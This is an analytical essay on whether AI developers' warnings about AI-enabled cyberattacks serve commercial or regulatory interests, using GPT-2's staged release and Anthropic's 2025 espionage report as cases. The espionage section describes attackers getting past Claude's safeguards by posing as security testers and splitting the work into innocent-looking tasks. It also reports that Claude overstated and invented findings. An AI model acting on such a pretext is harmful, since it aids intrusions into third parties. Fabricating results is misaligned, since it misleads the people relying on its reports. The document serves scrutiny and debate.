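# Warnings about AI-enabled cyberattacks and the charge that they serve the developers' commercial interests

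## What the charge says and how it can be tested

An AI-enabled cyberattack is an attack on computer systems in which an AI model does part of the work, such as finding weak points, writing code that exploits them, or running the intrusion. Several AI developers have warned that their own models could help attackers in this way, and have withheld some models from the public or offered them only to selected customers. The practice dates back to 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, a text generator. It drew wide attention again in 2026, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Critics say the warnings serve the companies' commercial interests by advertising the product, making access to it more valuable, or helping to win laws that would burden competitors.

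### Flaws and the tools that find them

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. Suppose a hospital's booking page sets aside memory for a patient's name of up to 64 characters, but the programmer forgot to make the page check the length. If someone enters 200 characters, the extra ones overwrite adjacent memory, which may include the address of the instruction the computer should run next. Most overlong names just crash the page. An exploit is working code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to gain access or control. Here it would be a "name" whose last characters send the computer to the attacker's instructions. A patch is the repair, in this case a line of code that rejects names over 64 characters. A zero-day is a vulnerability the software's maker does not yet know about, or that attackers use before a fix exists. The term means that the maker has had zero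 days to repair it.

A tool that finds flaws helps both attackers and defenders, because finding the missing length check is the same task whether the searcher wants to repair the page or break into the hospital. The defender must then write a patch, make sure it breaks nothing else, and get every hospital that runs the page to install it, while the attacker needs only one hospital that has not. The attacker can also locate the flaw by comparing the old version with the patched one. But the maker usually has the source code and can search it before anyone installs the program. So it is not obvious in advance whether a better search tool favours attack or defence. Much depends on who has the tool first, how quickly patches are installed, and whether the tool only finds flaws or also writes the exploit, which is often the harder step.

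Developers measure these abilities partly on a cyber range, a simulated network where testers can run attacks safely. They publish the results in a system card, their own report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. Success on a range is weaker evidence than success against a real network whose staff notice intruders and respond.

### Three charges that need different evidence

The charge is that these warnings work as marketing, because a model too dangerous to release must be a very good one. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) argues that talk of human extinction makes a company's technology sound powerful, encourages investment and helps with recruitment, whether or not the concern is valid. The same reasoning applies fairly well to cyberattacks, since a customer who hears that a model finds flaws in old code may infer that it also writes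 good new code. Favourable publicity alone does not prove the charge. Better evidence would be a gap between a company's public statements and its own test results, warnings timed to fundraising rather than testing, or internal documents that discuss the warning as promotion.

The gatekeeping charge is that a company benefits commercially from restricting a model because it can choose its customers, charge them more and tie them to its other products. This can be tested by checking who got access, what they paid, and whether they included organisations with a great need for defence but little money. It would also support the charge if a company lifted its restrictions on the day a competitor launched a similar product, even though the risk had not changed.

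The charge that a model can do no more than older tools is hard to reconcile with the crudest version of the marketing charge, because customers who obtain such a model will soon notice and stop paying for privileged access. A critic can still hold both views, for instance by arguing that the model is good at programming but mediocre at breaking into systems, but must then explain which ability the customers are paying for.

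Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. To support a charge of capture in this strict sense, a critic must identify a rule, or at least an official decision, give a reason to think it harms the public, and provide evidence linking it to the company's influence. A self-serving press release is not capture if no legislature or agency acts on it.

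### Where the theory of capture comes from

The usual starting point is *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), in which the Chicago economist Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. He listed four things an industry may want from the state's power to coerce: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures affecting substitutes and complements, and price-fixing. Control of entry can be worth more than cash, because the firms in an industry would have to share a subsidy with every newcomer it attracted. One of his examples was the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

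Stigler's study of trucks most closely resembles the dispute over AI. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, with the public justification that heavy trucks damage roads. Stigler compared the limits across 48 states and found that the railways' interest had shaped them, even though the hazard to roads was real. States with better highways allowed heavier trucks, as one would expect if the limits protected roads. But the limits were also looser where farmers owned many trucks, and where railways hauled freight over long distances and so were less threatened by trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but 14,000 pounds if it served only one.

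Stigler's theory is less simple than its reputation suggests. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. He also did not claim that regulation always favours the largest firms. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest only 3.8 percent, because small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. A ProMarket retrospective, published fifty years later, counts overclaiming as perhaps the article's most notable weakness. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a milder version of the theory by the economist Sam Peltzman. On this view, even a rule that improves health or safety on balance can weaken competition, since large established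 firms handle compliance costs far better than small ones. Peltzman's examples are the American requirement that new drugs be proven safe and effective, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, which led many smaller banks to leave the market. If this is right, showing that an AI law would burden small developers is not enough to show that it is a bad law.

*Bootleggers and Baptists*, published in 1983 by the economist Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, offers an explanation for why such rules find so much support. While reviewing proposed regulations for the government some years earlier, Yandle was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared he would succeed in removing them. He named his explanation after two groups that supported American laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists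 campaigned for the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws shut down the competition for a day. Yandle thought such ventures succeed best where there is a genuine public concern to address. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, he later called the theory "perhaps novel but crude".

We can't judge whether the Baptists were right about drink from the bootleggers' profits. Applying Yandle's story to AI is more complicated because his moralists and profiteers were different people, while an AI developer that warns of cyberattacks and asks for regulation may be both.

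### Capture in AI policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that is contrary to the public interest and that industry influence brought about. The paper adapts this definition from the modern literature, including Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 review, which is its source for the requirement of industry influence. Both conditions are necessary, so a good law that a company persuaded a legislature to pass is not capture, and neither is a bad law that legislators devised unaided. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a related caution from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter that a match between a rule and one group's wishes does not by itself establish capture.

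The definition is demanding, and nobody can use it to diagnose capture without first saying what the public interest is. In early 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions and collected 14 different goals for regulation. They did not contact anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Most of the experts did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy.

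A majority of the interviewees worried about rules that were too weak, or about having no rules at all, whereas popular accusations usually claim that large companies seek strict rules to keep small ones out. Only three interviewees discussed using AI policy to affect competition. One thought that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Another thought that developers were not yet trying to influence competition this way because they had not successfully commercialised their products. The second reason is weaker now, given what the leading developers earn. The first still has some force, but it applies to companies that train the largest models and not to the many that adapt or resell them.

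Later work also finds that most of the pressure is for weaker rules. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) maps industry interference in AI law and oversight. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the dominant narratives the paper found were that regulation stifles innovation and amounts to red tape. In contrast, *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) defends the older worry. It argues that new technologies frighten people, legislators respond with special laws, and the companies with most at stake shape the details, so that the laws end up protecting them. Dickinson argues for legislative restraint in general, and the argument does not depend on any particular warning being false.

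A company could also use warnings to obtain lighter regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how evaluation frameworks, alignment techniques and similar safety measures can be used to influence the law. In Tran and colleagues' summary, the paper argues that technical claims about safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI firms. A developer doing this would describe a grave danger and then present its own procedures as the remedy. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may instead want the law to require what it already does, so that it avoids further expense while its competitors have to catch up. Yandle had found that the weavers of thirteenth-century London did much the same when they obtained a provision in Magna Carta that all cloth should have the dimensions of London cloth.

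Those who make the accusation of capture can also profit from it. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate accusers, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In 2023 the firm also announced that it would give money to candidates who opposed what it called misguided regulation. An investor in companies that would have to comply with a law has an obvious interest in claiming that their rivals engineered it.

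### What a profitable warning is worth as evidence

People in finance say that someone is "talking their own book" when they publicly state, as if disinterested, a view from which they profit. The phrase is a useful reproach, but it does not show whether the view is true. A roofer who reports a leak will earn money if the owner believes him, but the owner can check for the leak by inspecting the roof.

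AI developers nearly always have a profit motive, so we learn little by finding one in a given case. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, name three commercial incentives for safety research: a better reputation with customers and recruits, compliance with regulation, and more useful products. Their example of the last is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's preferences among its answers. Researchers first developed it for safety, and it also made the models more helpful to paying users. That profit is no reason to think the safety benefit wasn't real. Delaney and colleagues add that the values of a company's staff or leaders may lead to more safety work than the incentives predict, although they leave values out of their analysis.

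Motive matters when nobody can check a warning directly. An observer must then ask how likely the company would be to issue the same warning if there were no danger. Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. A costly signal is an act that gives observers information because someone who did not mean it would lose too much by doing it.

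A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Imagine 1,000 new models, of which 300 are really dangerous, so that the probability of danger before anyone speaks is 30%. Suppose that a developer warns the public with probability 0.95 if its model is dangerous, and with probability 0.8 if it is not, because warnings are cheap and bring good publicity. The dangerous models then produce 285 warnings and the harmless ones 560. Of the 845 warnings only 285 are true, and someone who hears a warning should raise the probability of danger from 30% to about 34%. This is Bayes' theorem, in which the probability after the evidence is

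P(danger | warning) = (0.95 × 0.3) / (0.95 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.34.

Now suppose that warning is expensive, for example because a company that warns must also give up sales, and that only 20% of developers with harmless models would still warn. The 700 harmless models then produce 140 warnings instead of 560. Of the 425 total warnings, 285 are true, so the probability that a warning is true rises to about 67%.

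The result depends on how much more often the warning comes when the danger is real than when it is not. A sacrifice that also deters honest developers is therefore less informative. If only half of those with dangerous models were willing to make it, the figure would be about 52%. The sacrifice may also be smaller than it looks. A company gives up little by postponing a release if it lacked the computers to serve the product, or if it sells the restricted version at a high price. The marketing and gatekeeping charges cannot show that the danger is absent, but if they are correct, the 0.2 in the example moves back towards 0.8 and the warning loses most of its value as evidence.

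An outside test can provide better evidence of whether a model is dangerous than any argument about motives. In the earlier example of a warning that is easy to make, the probability that the model is dangerous was 34% after the warning. If an independent tester reports danger for 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones (also invented figures), a positive report raises that probability to about 82%, and a negative one lowers it to about 5%.

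### Staged release and the objections to it

Developers who take their own warnings seriously have mostly turned to staged release, giving a model to a few users first and widening access in steps. A common form is trusted access, which gives vetted users capabilities that the public version refuses to provide. Developers restrict the public version partly with a safeguard classifier, a separate program that screens requests or answers and blocks or reroutes dangerous ones.

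The case for this rests on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools make possible. Restriction protects nobody if attackers can already do the same things with free software. Otherwise, it may give defenders a head start, a period with the capability before attackers can get something comparable. In the example of the booking page, the software's maker would run the new model first, find the missing check and distribute the patch before burglars had a similar tool. The head start helps only if it lasts longer than the patching takes, and it may be short. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that a capability that is expensive today will cost about a tenth as much within roughly a year, and he regards the most advanced models as a preview of what many more people, including criminals, will soon have.

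Another part of the case is that some releases are irreversible. Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot later withdraw access. The developer also cannot monitor most of the model's use or guarantee its safeguards, which, as Ball notes, people with the parameters can often remove with very little computing. A company that restricts access at first can still publish the parameters later. Ball nevertheless judged in 2025 that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed their marginal risks, and added that this could change with more capable models. Irreversibility is a reason to examine a model before publishing it, and how long that should take depends again on the size of the marginal risk.

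A standing objection to staged release is that it gives a private company control over access to a public good. The company's managers decide which banks, hospitals and governments may examine their defences with the best tool available, and those they turn away have no right of appeal. A government could set the criteria instead, though it would probably depend on the company for much of its information.

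Protection is also unequal, because large firms with security departments are the natural first users, while a small clinic or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may wait for months. The inequality is less severe when the first users repair shared software, since everyone who installs the patch benefits, and worse when the software is run only by the excluded organisation.

The hardest objection to answer is that when a company withholds a model from attackers, sceptics cannot test it either, so the public must rely on the system card. Wei and colleagues list withholding important information about AI systems as one way companies influence policymakers. A company can partly remedy the problem by admitting independent testers and letting them publish freely, or by disclosing the flaws its model found once patches exist, so that others can at least confirm that the flaws were real.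 Both take time, and in the meantime the company benefits from any attention the warning brings.

### Five questions for each case

The following questions apply to developers and accusers alike, although few cases offer evidence on all of them.

1. Could outsiders check the claim? The best check comes from people who have access to the model, do not depend on the developer for their income and may publish what they find. A list of confirmed flaws is useful too, but it does not show how much of the work the model did without human help.

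2. Did later evidence bear it out? Real attacks, or similar results from other companies' models, would count in favour of a warning. A quiet year is harder to interpret, since it is what one would expect both from a false alarm and from a precaution that worked.

3. What did the warning earn the developer, and what did it cost? Sales, investment and publicity belong on one side, and lost revenue, delays and conflicts with governments on the other.

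4. Which rule did the developer seek, and whom would it burden? A rule that would bind the developer more tightly than its competitors points away from capture, and one that merely writes the developer's existing practice into law deserves more suspicion.

5. What does the accuser stand to gain? A competitor, an investor or a publisher of open-weight models may profit if the public dismisses the warning. That is a reason to check the accusation with the same care as the warning, and no reason to think it false.

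## GPT-2 in 2019: the first staged release

The oldest of these cases had little to do with hacking. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit research laboratory, announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a sentence or two of text with several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". Critics of later cyber warnings cite this as the precedent. The later warnings also involve some of the same people, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement and went on to co-found Anthropic.

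### What OpenAI held back, and for how long

OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It produced reasonable samples about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit. It did worse on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

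OpenAI named four possible misuses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, mass-producing abusive or faked social media posts, and mass-producing spam and phishing messages. Only phishing, which tricks people into handing over passwords or opening harmful files, has much to do with computer security. The model would write the phishing messages but would not break into anything itself.

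OpenAI published a technical paper and a much smaller version of GPT-2, but withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. The announcement was more tentative than its reputation suggests. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and conceded that some researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time for discussion. It promised to return to the subject in six months but set no date for a full release.

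The plan to release GPT-2 in stages came later. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI revised its stance in May, when it published a second version and adopted the term "staged release". The last step of the release came on 5 November, according to Synced (2019).

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | no score reported |
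| May | 355 million | 23% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 50% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

Early accounts give the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million, because OpenAI had miscounted.

### What OpenAI measured between the steps

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019), OpenAI's report on the process, justifies the staged release as a way to allow time to study risks and benefits as the models got larger. OpenAI was assessing its own decision, but it gave the unreleased model to four outside research groups, which did part of the work.

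The credibility scores in the table come from a survey by the partners at Cornell University. In an earlier Cornell study, which OpenAI cited in August, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked some of the better samples, as someone running a disinformation campaign would. So the model could produce believable fake news with human help, as OpenAI had feared, though readers can believe an article is genuine without changing their minds because of it.

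OpenAI wrote in November that the small gain from the third model to the fourth made it more inclined to release the fourth. This argument from marginal risk is reasonable for a single step, but if a developer repeats it, small increases in risk can add up to a large one that nobody assessed as a whole.

However, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could get GPT-2 to write propaganda by fine-tuning it, or training it further, on their own texts. The researchers produced versions for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism.

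Detection was also too unreliable for practical use. OpenAI's best detector identified about 95% of the full model's text, but the company had estimated in August that a working system might need 99.9% accuracy or more. If 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website were machine-written, a detector that classified 95% of both kinds correctly would flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 human ones, so about five of every six flagged posts would be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag nearly all of the machine-written posts and only about ten human ones.

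By November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence" of actual misuse. It had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or real cases. It added that it could not be aware of all threats, and that motivated people could build such a model without waiting for a release.

### The copies

Several people had already built copies of GPT-2. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had never worked with this type of model, made a full-size copy in about 200 hours, mostly in April and May 2019. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he put his own spending at 600 to 800 euros, while a Google research programme lent him the expensive computers. He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to, but decided against it. He explained in an *Addendum* that his copy was weaker than the original but might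 have saved someone else much of the computing needed to make a better one.

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had published a full-size model. Some developers of similar models, including Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, had held back their own large versions. So the ability to build GPT-2 had spread within months, and the full-size model remained unpublished partly because others agreed to wait.

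Two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, worked with colleagues to publish a full-size copy of GPT-2, described in *OpenGPT-2*, after OpenAI's August release and before its final one. The students had no previous experience in language modelling. They rebuilt the withheld dataset from links on Reddit and adapted the code of Grover, a model whose makers had also withheld the largest versions. On most test datasets, the copy predicted text about as well as the original. They estimated that the computing, which Google provided, cost $50,000. They defended publishing the copy on the grounds that others could do the same, and that models of this kind were the best available tool for countering the text they generate.

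Withholding therefore kept a full-size GPT-2 from the public for between six and nine months. AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists the Brown copy as proof that a bad actor with enough skill and computing power could have made one too. The computing requirement matters because $50,000 is very little for a government that wants to spread propaganda but a lot for an ordinary spammer, and neither could count on Google to donate the computing. The copies show that the expertise was easy to acquire, which weakens the case for a strategy that relies on keeping methods secret. They are weaker evidence about models that cost far more to train.

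A developer can also lose control of a model much faster. Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a later survey of release methods, gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its maker at first let people use the model only through a hosted service, but the parameters leaked 12 days later.

### Publicity and reproducibility

Academic researchers in the field mostly disliked OpenAI's decision. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), written the day after the announcement, summarised their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had withheld it only to generate media hype. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called the affair a publicity stunt. According to the theory behind this charge, which Ryan Lowe set out in KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s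 GPT-2* (2019), newspapers cover research more eagerly if it sounds dangerous, and the coverage would make both OpenAI and its safety work look more important.

The best evidence for the theory is the way OpenAI handled the press. It briefed selected journalists under an embargo and let some of them use the full model, while the researcher Matt Gardner complained that he knew of no researcher who had seen it. The press then ran headlines about an AI too dangerous to release. According to The Next Web, OpenAI then explained that it had not meant to suggest it knew GPT-2 was dangerous, only that it wasn't sure the model was safe, and that it was more concerned about text generators in general. Anyone who read the original post could have worked this out, but most of the public saw only the headlines.

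This is evidence that OpenAI got publicity from the warning and handled it carelessly. It does not establish that OpenAI issued the warning to get publicity, and Lowe acknowledged that he was partly guessing about OpenAI's dealings with journalists. OpenAI may also have gained recruits, since the post ended with a note that it was hiring. It was not selling privileged access to GPT-2, so the gatekeeping charge hardly applies.

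The complaint about reproducibility was more serious. Scientists check one another's results by repeating them, which they could not fully do without the model, the code or the data. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, told OpenAI on Twitter that it was spreading fear and thwarting reproducibility. She also argued, as VentureBeat reported, that the restriction would hurt students and academics with few resources and do little to stop malicious people from copying the model. The fact that two students could rebuild GPT-2 supports her point about copying, since a determined propagandist could have done the same. But it also suggests that the setback to science was modest, at least for researchers who could borrow the computers.

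The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that OpenAI had published a list of dangers instead of a rigorous risk assessment, and had prevented anyone else from making one. EFF also rejected the comparison with "responsible disclosure", the practice of keeping a software flaw secret until the maker has repaired it. No comparable repair can protect the public against convincing fake text. The head start was therefore of little use to defenders, who could do hardly anything with it except study detection, which was still not good enough when the nine months ended.

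EFF asked OpenAI to at least give academics the full model. OpenAI partly did so from May, through partners it chose itself. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access, so that testers can publish unflattering results without fear of losing it.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI replied that it was testing a publication norm before the stakes got higher. It expected AI researchers to need rules about what to publish, as biotechnologists and security researchers already did, and it wanted a specific case to debate. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage, two of its researchers, added that they were not highly confident that people would use the model for more good than bad.

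OpenAI had already given this explanation in its February post, before the criticism, and its later conduct fits it fairly well. By November other groups had released larger language models, so holding back GPT-2 could do little to protect anyone. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to complete what it called a test case. Some researchers had welcomed the experiment from the start. EFF had feared that other laboratories would come to see secrecy as acceptable, and would presumably be less pleased that some developers followed OpenAI's example.

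### Did nothing happen?

Critics cited GPT-2 again in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview because it could find software flaws. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson wrote in *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, published in The Straits Times, that OpenAI had eventually distributed GPT-2 "and nothing happened" except greater curiosity about its work. The New Statesman traced the industry's habit of using fear to sell its products to the GPT-2 episode and noted that OpenAI "released it anyway".

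OpenAI and its partners detected no serious misuse of the smaller versions during nine months of 2019, but this doesn't show that no harm followed or that the warning was false. OpenAI reported the finding on the day it released the full model, so it doesn't cover what people did with that model afterwards. Olson offers no evidence about that period either.

Misuse of this kind is also hard to detect. A propagandist has no reason to announce that a machine wrote his posts, and the detectors of 2019 could not reliably identify them. The more likely monitors were to notice misuse, the stronger the evidence that an absence of reports provides against it. Suppose the probability of serious misuse was 30% beforehand (an invented figure). An absence of reports lowers it to about 4% if monitors had a 90% chance of catching such misuse, but only to about 18% if they had a 50% chance.

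Critics can fairly say that OpenAI never showed that the delay prevented any harm, and that a warning hedged so carefully that no outcome could count against it deserves little credit when nothing goes wrong. But the criticism that OpenAI "released it anyway" is weak, because the company had said since May that it was releasing the model in steps. The criticism would be stronger if OpenAI had ignored its own results, which were mixed. The small rise in credibility favoured release, while the propaganda experiments and the weak detectors did not.

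A year with little reported misuse of GPT-2 is also weak evidence about stronger models. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable. The New Statesman article that mocks the GPT-2 warning similarly reports that most criminals found the malicious chatbots that followed ChatGPT laughable, but now use the leading commercial models to find vulnerabilities and write exploits.

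The GPT-2 precedent can reasonably make people slower to trust a warning from the same authors when there is no other evidence. With software flaws, other evidence is more often available.

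## The espionage campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to spy on companies and government agencies. Unlike the warning about GPT-2, the report described misuse that Anthropic said had already happened. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002, where GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group". The company believed the campaign was the first documented cyberattack to run at scale largely without human intervention. Most of the evidence was in Anthropic's own records, so outsiders had to judge the account by what the company chose to publish.

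### Anthropic's account of the operation

Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it banned accounts as it identified them, worked with the authorities, and notified affected organisations where it thought this appropriate.

The attackers used Claude Code, a programming tool that lets Claude run commands as well as write code. They built a program that divided each attack into small jobs, handed them to several copies of Claude, and connected the model to network scanners, password crackers and similar tools. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful work, so the attackers claimed to be employees of a security firm testing a client's defences and assigned jobs that each looked legitimate in isolation. The pretence worked until the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems.

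People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did most of the work in between.

| Stage | Claude's work | Human decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Almost none | Which organisations to attack |
| Surveying | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Whether the findings were worth pursuing |
| Breaking in | Found weaknesses, wrote and tested exploits | Whether to go ahead with the attack |
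| Spreading | Collected passwords and other credentials and tried them on further systems | Whether to enter especially sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | What to take |

Claude also kept records throughout, so that another operator could take over or resume an interrupted attack. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours on extracting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on it. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each hacking campaign.

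The group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, but Anthropic confirmed only "a handful of successful intrusions". Some press coverage missed this distinction. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* begins by saying Anthropic claimed at least 30 breaches.

Anthropic also reported that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It claimed to have obtained credentials that turned out not to work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check everything, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its online summary, changing "thousands of requests per second" to "thousands of requests, often multiple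 per second", a far lower rate.

### Objections from security practitioners

Many practitioners complained that the report gave defenders nothing to search for. Reports of this kind usually list indicators of compromise, traces such as an attacker's internet addresses, domain names or the digital fingerprints of malicious files. A company can search its own records for them and may discover that it was a victim too. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that "in terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report". A specialist who goes by djnn, quoted in The Stack, asked which tools the attackers had used, what they had taken, and how a response team could recognise an AI agent on its network.

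Indicators would also have let outsiders check Anthropic's account. Anthropic could see what the attackers asked Claude to do, but had no comparable view of the victims' networks. A victim that found a listed address in its own logs could have corroborated the account with separate evidence. The security firm Volexity had published indicators in October 2025, in a report on a suspected Chinese group it called UTA0388. Volexity had to infer that the group used a language model from the group's pace, the variety of its campaigns and some nonsensical decisions. Anthropic, which had much more direct evidence of the AI's role, published far less that others could test.

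Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to share them with the general public. Private sharing is defensible because attackers can learn from published indicators which addresses and methods to abandon. But it leaves out organisations without such agreements, and the public cannot verify the campaign unless a recipient reports what it found.

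The attribution to China was equally hard to check. Anthropic's report expressed "high confidence" in it but gave no supporting evidence. Klein later said that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored attackers, and that the targets matched the likely interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off, and appeared inactive on a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was further evidence he couldn't disclose. The working hours are weak evidence, since ordinary criminals in the same time zone could keep them and an impostor could imitate them. The overlap in infrastructure would be much stronger evidence, but outsiders can't assess it without the details.

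Some experts found it odd that Chinese spies would use an American company's model. The security researcher known as the Grugq asked why they had to use Anthropic's if China was doing so well in AI. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, said she would have expected them to build something in-house, where Anthropic could not watch them. She suggested that they wanted to be seen, as a message to Washington. A simpler explanation is that Claude was good at the work and the operators accepted the risk of losing some accounts. OpenAI had reported in October that suspected China-linked attackers were using its models too.

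Beaumont also objected that the techniques were "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Anthropic had already written that the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, and had concluded that an attacker's abilities now depend more on organising common tools than on inventing new ones. The two sides agreed about the tools but disagreed about how much Claude added to them, which is the question of marginal risk. Klein estimated that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people, but Anthropic published no comparison with ordinary automation that would let others check the estimate.

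Daniel Card, another security professional, said that most organisations still can't enforce good passwords or patch the servers they know about, and that attackers wreck them with simple scripts. Companies therefore have good reason to fix their passwords before worrying about AI, but his remark is weak grounds for dismissing the report. If simple methods are enough to break into most organisations, a tool that lets one person use those methods on thirty organisations at once could do a lot of damage.

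Anthropic also never defined the 80 to 90% figure. The full report applies it to "tactical" work, while the online summary applies it to the whole campaign. Klein told CyberScoop that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part of the entire system. Counting that work could greatly lower the figure, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose Claude does work equivalent to 180 hours of human labour, and people spend 20 hours supervising it. Claude then does 90% of the tactical work. If people also spent 400 hours building the framework, Claude's share of the whole project falls to 30%. If the attackers reuse the framework without further building and the total tactical work triples, Claude's share rises to 54%, or 540 hours out of 1,000.

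Klein also said that people reviewed Claude's output before it moved on to the next step, and added, "That's why we said it's not fully automatic or fully agentic." This is hard to reconcile with the online summary, which described an attack "executed without substantial human intervention". A few approvals may take little time and still determine whether an attack succeeds, especially when the model invents some of its results.

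Card called the whole report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. There is some evidence that Anthropic oversold its findings. The report's summary made a stronger claim than the details supported, and the report ended by advising security teams to experiment with AI for defence, which Anthropic sells. The critics had also seen Anthropic exaggerate before. In 2024 Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, claimed that its Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities with trivial prompting. The researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that the model appeared to have invented both the flaw and the patch in Clinton's example.

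But the report also included much that a simple advertisement would leave out, such as Claude's fabrications and the attackers' use of a cover story to get past its safeguards. The critics showed that Anthropic had overstated how autonomously Claude had acted and withheld what was needed to check the claim, but they did not disprove the intrusions themselves.

Other experts thought the disclosure was valuable despite its gaps. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for it but wanted to know which tasks the AI had accelerated, how often people had intervened, and where the model had failed. She also asked for prompts and code samples so that defenders could learn from them. Saade thought the report showed that tools like Claude give attackers speed and scale, but wondered whether that was enough for hackers to put up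 with the tools' limitations.

### LeCun's accusation

After Anthropic published the report, the Democratic senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation of AI. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, replied that Murphy was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". He accused Anthropic of frightening everyone with "dubious studies" so that open-source models would be "regulated out of existence".

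Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reports that LeCun had already accused the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. He feared that a few companies would end up controlling AI. A month before the dispute with Murphy, David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had also accused Anthropic of using fear to seek regulatory capture.

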